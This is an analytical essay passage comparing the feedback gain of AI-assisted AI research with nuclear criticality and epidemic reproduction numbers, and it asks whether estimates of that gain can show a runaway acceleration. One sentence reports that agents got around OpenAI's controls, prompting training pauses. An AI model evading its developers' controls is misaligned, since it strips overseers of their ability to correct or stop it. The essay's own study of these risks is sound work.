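| Layers built | Foil activity, A | R²/A | Forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
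| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi predicted that the pile would cross the threshold at about layer 56, and the crew stopped building at layer 57. The straight-line forecasts become more accurate as the pile grows. Here they err on the safe side, since a crew that relied on them would have started taking care too early.

Readings far below the threshold are less useful. Hutchinson and colleagues applied the inverse method to measurements that physicists at Los Alamos had made on uranium-235 spheres in 1944 and 1945. Estimates of the critical mass from the smaller spheres varied widely. The largest sphere, at about 14 to 15 kg, had roughly a third of the critical mass. It gave a best estimate of 50.8 kg, about 10 per cent above the 46.4 kg given by modern nuclear data.

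### The same sum for research

In the Jones model, the growth rate of software efficiency also settles if G is below one. As before, research effort grows at the rate s + ηg, where s comes from outside inputs, and on a balanced growth path g is r times that:

g = r(s + ηg) = rs + Gg

Solving for g gives:

g = rs/(1 − G)

This has the same form as the formula for the pile, with rs in place of the source and G in place of k. Outside inputs alone would produce a growth rate of rs. Feedback from that growth adds G times rs, feedback from that addition adds G² times rs, and so on. In total, feedback multiplies the growth rate by about 2.3 when G is 0.56, by 5 when G is 0.8, and by 10 when G is 0.9. These figures come from the model, and nobody has checked them against a real laboratory.

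A field could change enormously without reaching the threshold. If r is 1 and outside inputs triple every year, software efficiency would also triple every year without feedback. It would eventually grow about twelvefold a year if G were 0.56, and more than two hundredfold a year if G were 0.8.

The formula also supplies a counterpart to the inverse-count plot:

rs/g = 1 − G

Someone who tracked this ratio over the years and saw it heading toward zero would know that the threshold was coming. Multiplying by s corrects for the growth of outside inputs, much as R² corrected for the growth of the pile.

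But r has to come from a period in which AI contributed little, just as the reference count has to come from before the operator moves the rod. If r is calculated by dividing today's g by today's s, the ratio is 1 by construction and G is always zero. The 2026 calibration has nearly the same problem, because its r of 1 leaves AI's own contribution out of research effort. If AI had been adding to effort at the calibrated strength throughout the calibration period, total effort would have grown 1.56 times as fast, so r would be 0.64 and G would be 0.36 instead of 0.56. The calibration's figure for software progress mostly predates useful coding agents, so an r of 1 may be right for that time, but using it now assumes that r hasn't changed since.

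### Why early readings look alike

A pile has to settle before its count means anything, and so does research. Write g* for the settled growth rate, rs/(1 − G). The growth equation then becomes:

d(ln g)/dt = λs(1 − g/g*)

This is a logistic curve, which rises quickly at first and then flattens as g approaches g* at the rate λs. With λ at 0.5 and outside inputs tripling every year, that rate is about 0.55 a year, so the lag is a little under two years. If λ were 1, the lag would be about eleven months.

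To see what an observer would notice, suppose that a laboratory starts with no feedback and that G then jumps to a fixed value. After t years, the growth rate as a multiple of its starting value is 1/((1 − G) + Ge^(−λst)):

| G | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 5 |
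| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.61 | 2.50 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 1.32 | 1.73 | 3.0 | 9.0 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 1.36 | 1.87 | 3.75 | 45 | infinite after 4.4 years |

After six months, a field that will level off (G = 0.9) has sped up by 28 per cent, and one that will run away (G = 1.1) by 36 per cent. The growth rate at first rises by λsG a year, which changes smoothly as G passes the threshold of one. The two cases separate clearly only after several years, by which time the runaway case is almost over.

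The Chicago pile behaved similarly when it was very close to critical. Fermi found that the neutron level took about four hours to respond when the control rod was one centimetre from the critical position. A pile slightly below the threshold and one slightly above it would both have shown a slow rise for the first few minutes. Fermi could tell them apart by leaving the rod in place and waiting.

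AI laboratories can't hold G constant while someone measures it. Suppose research has settled at a G of 0.2, and G then climbs steadily to 1 over two years as better models take on more of the work. When G reaches 1, software progress is only about 65 per cent faster than at the start. An observer who used the formula for settled research would calculate a G of 0.51.

In principle one can correct for this by measuring how quickly g itself is rising. With x for its yearly proportional change:

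1 − G = r(s − x/λ)/g

The correction depends on λ, which is poorly known. Suppose that r is 1, outside inputs triple every year, and progress is 31 per cent faster than it was without feedback and is speeding up by 23 per cent a year. Then G is 0.40 if λ is 1, 0.56 if λ is 0.5, and 1.05 if λ is 0.2, which would mean the field is already past the threshold. Even perfect measurements of growth would be consistent with all three values.

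### What the trends since 2024 show

The best continuous record is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, depending on the start and end dates. Epoch AI's figures up to September 2026 show no clear speed-up within that period, although the pace is almost twice the pace before April 2024.

The feedback loop probably didn't cause that earlier jump. As late as February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, so AI can hardly have doubled the pace of AI research a year before. Reasoning models and higher spending are more likely explanations.

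The steady pace since then is more informative, and one can compare it with the model. On the calibration's figures, a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency adds about 7.1 points to the index. If training compute grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, it adds another 7.8. Together they give 14.9 points a year without any feedback, which matches the record well. The table adds feedback of various strengths, again starting suddenly and with λ at 0.5:

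| G | Points gained in the first year | Points gained in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.9 | 29.8 |
| 0.56 | 16.0 | 34.2 |
| 0.9 | 16.9 | 39.2 |
| 1.1 | 17.6 | 44.5 |

Two years at the observed pace would add 28 to 32 points. If G had been 0.9 or more since the autumn of 2024, the index should have gained at least seven points more than it did. Even a G of 0.56 over the whole two years fits poorly, which supports the view that feedback was weaker for most of the period.

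The first-year column is much less helpful. A G of 0.9 and a G of 1.1 differ by 0.7 points, less than the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor. No feedback and a runaway differ by 2.7 points, not much more than the spread between published estimates of the trend. If strong feedback began in late 2025, when coding agents became much more capable, the index could not yet show it.

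The time horizons METR measures, by contrast, have clearly been growing faster. METR put their doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and, in January 2026, at 89 days for the period since 2024. Anthropic later put it at roughly four months. This doesn't necessarily mean that software efficiency is growing faster too. If models learn to notice and undo their own mistakes, for example, they can suddenly manage far longer tasks without any change in the pace of research.

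In September 2026 Anthropic reported a more direct test and found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic is better placed than outsiders to detect one because it can see its own staff, chips and unreleased models. The result is consistent with its earlier estimate that a fourfold gain in staff productivity less than doubles the pace of progress.

How tightly this limits G depends on how long the feedback has been running. In the model, a settled field whose progress has less than doubled must have a G below 0.5. The limit is 0.75 if the feedback started two years ago and about 1.2 if it started one year ago, so in the one-year case G could be above the threshold without progress having doubled. A larger λ would tighten the one- and two-year limits. With λ at 1, one year without a doubling would put G below 0.75.

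### Changing inputs, tests and pauses

All these comparisons assume that outside inputs grow at a constant rate. The range for staff growth alone is two- to threefold a year, which leaves room for large errors. If outside inputs quadrupled every year instead of tripling, the settled growth rate would be 26 per cent higher at any given G, and an observer could mistake the effect of extra hiring and chips for feedback.

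A slowdown in inputs can hide feedback just as easily. If training compute went from growing 3.3-fold a year to doubling, the index would rise about 3.3 points a year more slowly. Software progress could then speed up by 46 per cent and the index would still rise at the old rate. This may be happening if, as Ho thinks, training compute has grown little over the past year.

The tests resemble a detector that stops responding at high counts. METR regards time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by the spring of 2026. Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive because people have to do them too. Epoch AI's index lasts longer because it can add harder benchmarks as scores on the old ones near the maximum, but each replacement changes the measuring instrument partway through. Estimates of software progress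 also change what they measure. Comparing an old threefold rate for pre-training with Ho's tenfold guess for all of training would give a G of 0.52 by the inverse ratio, but much of that could come from the wider definition.

In 2026 companies also began to interrupt their own training for safety reasons. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, paused more in September after agents got around its controls, and shelved a model that it had planned to release in October. Such pauses slow the measured pace without changing how strongly better software would speed up research. The Chicago crew had a comparable problem while building the upper layers, because cadmium strips held down the neutron level. They could take the strips out once a day, read the instruments and put them back, but a company that has stopped a training run because it is unsafe can't restart it for a day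 to take a reading.

Better data would help with some of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish three things above all: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. The first two would supply g and most of the data needed for s, so outsiders could plot the inverse ratio instead of guessing it from benchmark scores. The third is relevant to η, which a company could also measure directly with the randomised trial of newer and older models described earlier. Such a trial is closer to the small piles of 1942 than to the daily foil readings, and the company wouldn't have to wait two years for the growth rate to settle.

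## Do the estimates meet the standard set for physical threshold parameters?

Estimates of the loop gain, G, fall well short of the standard set for k. Nuclear engineers calculate k from data on each material, test the calculation against experiments with known results, and keep an extra margin for undiscovered errors. G is almost as clearly defined as k, but nobody has calculated it from independently measured parts or tested an estimate on a field whose true value was known. The reproduction number of an epidemic is a fairer comparison. Early estimates for COVID-19 were very rough but still useful because they all lay above one, while estimates of G fall on both sides of one.

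### How engineers establish k for a fuel store

Before a power company stores fresh fuel in racks, an engineer has to calculate k, because it would be unsafe to find the threshold by adding fuel until a chain reaction starts. The calculation starts from the dimensions of the racks and the cross-sections of every material in them. A cross-section measures how likely a neutron of a given energy is to split a nucleus, be absorbed by it or bounce off it. Physicists measure most cross-sections in separate experiments and fill some gaps with theory. A computer program typically follows a large number of simulated neutrons through the racks and counts the neutrons they produce.

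Engineers test the program on critical experiments, which are laboratory assemblies that physicists have adjusted until the chain reaction just sustains itself. The true k of these assemblies is therefore very close to one. If the program calculates 0.995 for an assembly with a true k of 1.000, it has a bias of −0.005.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published detailed advice on these tests in 2025, in *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*. Under this advice, the experiments must resemble the planned store in their materials, layout and neutron energies, because the bias varies with all three. For example, experiments with thick steel around the fuel may be a poor guide to the bias in racks with thin steel panels between the fuel assemblies. The result also applies only to the same version of the program, nuclear data and computer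 system. Even after an operating system update, engineers have to confirm that the program still works as before.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP) Handbook* (2025) describes experiments on 5,184 critical, near-critical or subcritical arrangements from facilities around the world.

The best known is Lady Godiva, a bare sphere of highly enriched uranium that physicists at Los Alamos assembled from nested hemispheres in the early 1950s. Its k is 1.000, with an uncertainty of 0.001. Hutchinson, Goda and colleagues, in *Why Lady Godiva Should be Replaced as the Default Validation Experiment*, compare it with similar spheres from later experiments:

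| Experiment | Measured k | Calculated k | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godiva, early 1950s | 1.0000 ± 0.0010 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 |
| ORSphere, 1970s, first arrangement | 1.0031 ± 0.0007 | 1.0050 | +0.0019 |
| ORSphere, second arrangement | 0.9966 ± 0.0007 | 0.9989 | +0.0023 |
| MUSiC, 2021, first arrangement (preliminary) | 1.0007 | 1.0000 | −0.0007 |
| MUSiC, second arrangement (preliminary) | 1.0008 | 0.9997 | −0.0011 |

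The exact result for Godiva is the least informative in the table. Specialists have often remarked that the compilers of nuclear data "tune" the cross-sections until Godiva comes out at exactly one. Bess, Briggs and Marshall (2013) reported in *What If Lady Godiva Was Wrong?* that calculations for newer experiments with the same kind of metal came out consistently low, but Hutchinson, Goda and colleagues see no clear trend of that sort with more recent data. The two ORSphere results are still off by about three times the stated experimental uncertainty, so either the nuclear data or the measurements are slightly wrong. However, the largest error in the table is less than a quarter of one per cent.

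The 2026 calibration of G is like a calibration to Godiva with no other spheres to test it on. Its inputs come from the past progress of AI research, and there is no second, similar case on which to test the result.

### Why the limit is 0.95 and not 1

Despite this accuracy, American operators may not store fuel at a calculated k of 0.99. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criticality accident requirements*, the engineer must assume that the racks hold the most reactive fuel allowed and are flooded with pure water. Even then, k must not exceed 0.95 "at a 95 percent probability, 95 percent confidence level". Roughly, the operator has to be 95 per cent confident that the limit would hold in at least 95 per cent of such cases. If a thin fluid such as mist or foam would help the chain reaction more than water, the limit for that case is 0.98.

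Fuel factories have no single limit on the calculated multiplication factor, so each operator has to justify its own. NRC's 2006 *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* explains how. The operator starts at one and subtracts the bias of the program that calculates the factor, the uncertainty in that bias, and a further margin for unknown errors. In an invented example, if the program's results are 0.005 too low, the uncertainty is 0.010, and the further margin is 0.020, the limit is 0.965.

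The further margin must be at least 0.02, even under the best conditions. The NRC's reasons are that physicists generally know cross-sections only to within one or two per cent, and that programmers have occasionally found old bugs that changed the calculated k by about as much. None of the published ranges for r or G includes an allowance like this.

The NRC also warns its staff that a low k doesn't make a process safe. A vessel of dry uranium oxide powder can be far below the threshold and still become critical if somebody adds water. Natural uranium in ordinary water, by contrast, can have a k close to one but never above it. Safety depends on how much would have to change before the system crossed the threshold, and whether that change could plausibly happen.

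### A rougher number that was still useful

The reproduction number of an epidemic is the average number of people one infected person infects. Cases multiply if it is above one and die out if it is below. When some groups mix more than others, epidemiologists make a table of how many people in each group are infected by one case from each group. The reproduction number is the dominant eigenvalue of that table, as k is of the neutron transport equation. Unlike k, the reproduction number depends on behaviour, so the same virus spreads faster in a crowded city than in a village, and more slowly once people stay at home.

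Liu, Gayle and colleagues (2020), in *The reproductive number of COVID-19 is higher compared to SARS coronavirus*, reviewed twelve early studies, whose estimates ranged from 1.4 to 6.49, with a median of 2.79. An error that large would make an estimate of k useless, but every estimate of the reproductive number was above one, so they all implied that the epidemic would grow unless something changed.

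The early studies implied different targets for stopping the epidemic's growth. A country has to prevent a share of infections equal to 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number. That share is 29 per cent at the lowest estimate of R, 64 per cent at the median and 85 per cent at the highest. If a lockdown prevents two thirds of infections, the median estimate falls to 0.93, but the range runs from 0.47 to 2.2, so the early studies no longer show whether the epidemic is growing.

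By that stage, health officials had a better test, which didn't require knowing the exact value of R. If new cases fell over a few weeks while testing stayed the same, R was below one. The equivalent test for G would be to watch whether software progress keeps speeding up by itself, which could take years, as the comparison with inverse counts showed.

### G against the same criteria

| Criterion | k | Reproduction number | G |
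|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | clear, once the system has a boundary | clear, for a given population and its behaviour | mostly clear, but depends on which loops count |
| Theory from components | yes, from cross-sections and geometry | partly, from contacts and the infectious period | no, r comes from past totals |
| Repeatable measurement | similar spheres agree to about 0.2 per cent | early estimates differed more than fourfold | no, r for language models is 0.96 or 1.9 depending on the method |
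| Validation by prediction | thousands of experiments with a known answer | partly, new cases test forecasts within weeks | no, there is no field with a known G |
| Error compared with the distance from one | small at a limit of 0.95 | small in early 2020, large after a lockdown | large, with values from about 0.05 to 1.2 |
| Usable margin | yes, 0.95 for flooded fuel racks | informal | none yet |

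G does best on definition. Its value doesn't depend on the units used to measure software, and choosing which loops to include is no worse a problem than defining a reactor's boundary.

The lack of a theory built up from components is more serious. Cunningham and colleagues split G into three factors, but each is an average over a whole company or industry. A component theory would predict r for a laboratory nobody had studied, using smaller facts such as how many experiments it takes to find a one per cent improvement and how many of the steps AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues describe the science of AI capabilities as still in its infancy. Forethought acknowledges that its simulation doesn't represent how AI systems would improve software, whether by producing training data or by designing new algorithms. The simulation extrapolates from how much research past doublings of efficiency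 took.

Without such a theory, researchers often have to ask people for their impressions, and the answers depend on the wording. In one of the surveys behind Forethought's simulation, five researchers estimated how many times faster AI progress would be in a scenario of full automation, with 900 times as much research labour. Their estimates of the total speed-up ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. When the same five people estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs, the geometric mean was 14, almost three times as high.

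Validation is the hardest criterion to meet, because it requires a case with a known answer. Physicists can build a pile with a k of one and recognise it by its steady neutron level, but nobody can recognise a G of one this way, because outside inputs have grown in every field discussed here. The closest thing to validation is the forecast of Stockfish's later progress, which tested the Jones law with modest success but involved no AI researchers.

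Forecasts will eventually provide another test, though a weak one. In a 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. If this doesn't happen, the result will favour the superforecasters' view only slightly, because they gave it a 92 per cent chance and the experts gave it 80 per cent, a ratio of 1.15.

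Only one of the 18 combinations in the sensitivity table exceeded one, but this agreement doesn't make the error in G as tolerable as the error in the early 2020 COVID-19 estimates. Agreement about the side of the threshold was enough then, and the twelve studies had used different methods and data. All 18 values of G come from one formula and share its assumptions, so if one assumption is wrong, such as the even spread of AI's contribution over 16 index points, all 18 values shift together.

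No one has proposed a limit for G like the 0.95 for fuel racks, and a rough calculation shows why it would be hard to use. The highest value in the sensitivity table is about twice the central one. If the true G can be twice the estimate, an estimate has to be below 0.5 to rule out a value above one, and lower still to allow for unknown errors. The calibration of 0.56 is too high. A regulator who applied this limit would have to treat a laboratory as a possible runaway even though its progress might be well below the threshold.

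The NRC's two examples also apply to G. A laboratory with a G of 0.4 could be like the dry powder if the next model is about to take over most of the research, while one with a G of 0.9 might never cross the threshold if a lasting shortage of chips holds it there. An operator can lower k by spacing the racks further apart and can calculate the effect, but nobody knows how much a given rule, such as a cap on the computing power for AI researchers, would lower G.

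### Researchers work around obstacles

Yudkowsky's remark that uranium bricks don't push out a control rod points to a difference between a nuclear pile and AI research that better data alone would not remove. A cadmium strip absorbs the same share of neutrons even when the pile's operators would prefer that it absorbed fewer. But if a laboratory runs short of chips, its researchers look for ways to learn the same thing from smaller experiments, and capable AI systems could help them.

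Bottleneck estimates based on past data may therefore overstate how much a chip shortage would slow research. They reflect how laboratories used chips when the world's stock was growing more than threefold a year and laboratories had less reason to use them sparingly. Cunningham and colleagues say their models still need to include the choice of which research to automate and the direction in which researchers look for new ideas.

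Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to raise the upper end of the range of estimates, but it doesn't show that researchers can get around every bottleneck. However ingenious they are, they can't observe the result of a training run before the run has produced it. A workaround can also take more time or money than the obstacle did.

People outside the laboratories also respond, often in the opposite direction, and a fitted value of r does not account for their responses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They note that political and social barriers could stop a technically possible acceleration.

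In an epidemic, such responses tend to push the reproduction number towards one, because people become careful when cases rise and relax when they fall. There is less reason to expect this for G. A company that sees its research speeding up has a commercial reason to speed it up further, while the public may want it to slow down, and either pressure could prevail.

The people being measured can also influence the measurement. A company has a reason to report small gains from AI if it expects regulators to step in when G approaches one, and large gains if it is raising money. This concern applies to Anthropic's fourfold figure, which came from its own staff.

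### Is a rough number better than none?

Critics of such models worry that equations and simulations make guesses look like measurements. For instance, a reader who sees Forethought's 60 per cent odds of an acceleration without the explanation could easily mistake the figure for a finding, when it is a consequence of the chosen range. Other sceptics think returns to research are the wrong thing to study. They would rather know whether AI systems are getting better at particular skills that research requires, such as learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job.

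Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who wrote Forethought's simulation study, largely accept the first criticism. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, list "garbage in, garbage out" among its limitations and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. But they defend the broader conclusion that AI progress, averaged over the year after full automation, could easily be more than three times as fast as recent progress and could be more than ten times as fast. They say it won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

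The upper limit is the stronger part of this conclusion. Thirty years of progress in one year would require software to become about 30 orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought guesses that the physical limit is between 6 and 16, so even the high end would have to be wrong by about 14. The claim that progress could easily be more than three times as fast is less secure, because it depends on the initial speed-up from automation. Forethought assumes a factor between 2 and 32, partly on the basis of surveys like the one with five respondents.

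Defenders of rough estimates also argue that people who refuse to write down a number still rely on one. Someone who is sure that a shortage of chips will stop an explosion assumes that thinking can't replace many experiments, and someone who is sure of an explosion assumes that it can. Both have to state these assumptions when they use the model. The model also rules out some arguments, such as Good's inference from full automation to an explosion.

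This defence works for conditional claims but not for headline probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues sensibly don't give a probability. They calculate that an acceleration would need a response of 15 per cent per point, and compare this with their rough estimate of 9. A reader who distrusts the 9 can substitute another estimate and still compare it with the 15, though the 15 also rests on assumptions.

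### What would raise the standard

Ho and Whitfill's two estimates of r for language models differ by a factor of two. They think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and they recommend experiments instead.

One of their suggestions is to assign research teams different computing budgets at random. Like the trial of labour and compute that Cunningham and colleagues propose, this would help show how well thinking can replace experiments.

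Research results vary so much that a trial of extra labour would need many teams. If equally good teams typically differ by a factor of two in output, a laboratory would need about 230 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent gain, which is probably more than any company could spare. Detecting a doubling of output would take about 16 teams in each group, but people would notice an effect that large without a trial. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. This would make hundreds of teams affordable, but the results would be for teams of AI agents and might not apply to groups led by people.

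A second kind of experiment would test whether discoveries on small models still help on large ones. A laboratory could train models of increasing size with and without each new method and record how the gain changes. It would have to include methods that looked useless on small models, because testing only the ones that helped there would miss ideas that work only at scale. If most large gains were already visible on small models, computing power would be less of a bottleneck than sceptics think. The largest tests would be expensive, because finding out whether a method works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations could do this.

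Experiments could also separate better algorithms from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. A laboratory could train an old design on new data and a new design on old data, then compare both with the old design on old data. If data explained most of the gain, past values of r would partly reflect what companies spent on human experts and purchased text. AI systems might be able to produce such data, but the historical record wouldn't show whether they can.

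Other improvements require only that companies publish what they already know. Besides the three disclosures that they want most, Cunningham and colleagues ask for more detailed figures:

- the computing power used to train each model since 2024, for which public estimates are uncertain
- staff numbers, split by seniority and between researchers and engineers
- spending on experiments by research area and over time
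- total research spending, with a price index that the company constructs itself

They consider their requests feasible, but competitors could learn a lot from exact budgets. Companies could reveal less by publishing only growth rates and shares, which are all the ratio method needs to calculate r. Outsiders would still have to trust the figures. The nuclear handbook has a technical review group, and each participating country manages its own part of the work. A similar group for AI would need access to confidential records, and companies would have to agree on what counts as a researcher or an experiment.

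According to notes from an NRC discussion, a critical experiment costs between $425,000 and $2.1 million and takes two to four and a half years. Large AI companies could afford many studies at that price, but they couldn't wait that long for the results. Uranium-235's properties haven't changed since the early 1950s, so engineers can still use the Godiva results. But a trial of how much an AI model helps researchers starts to go out of date when the next model appears, often within months. For G, a cheap measurement that companies repeat with every new model would be more useful than a precise one that takes four years.
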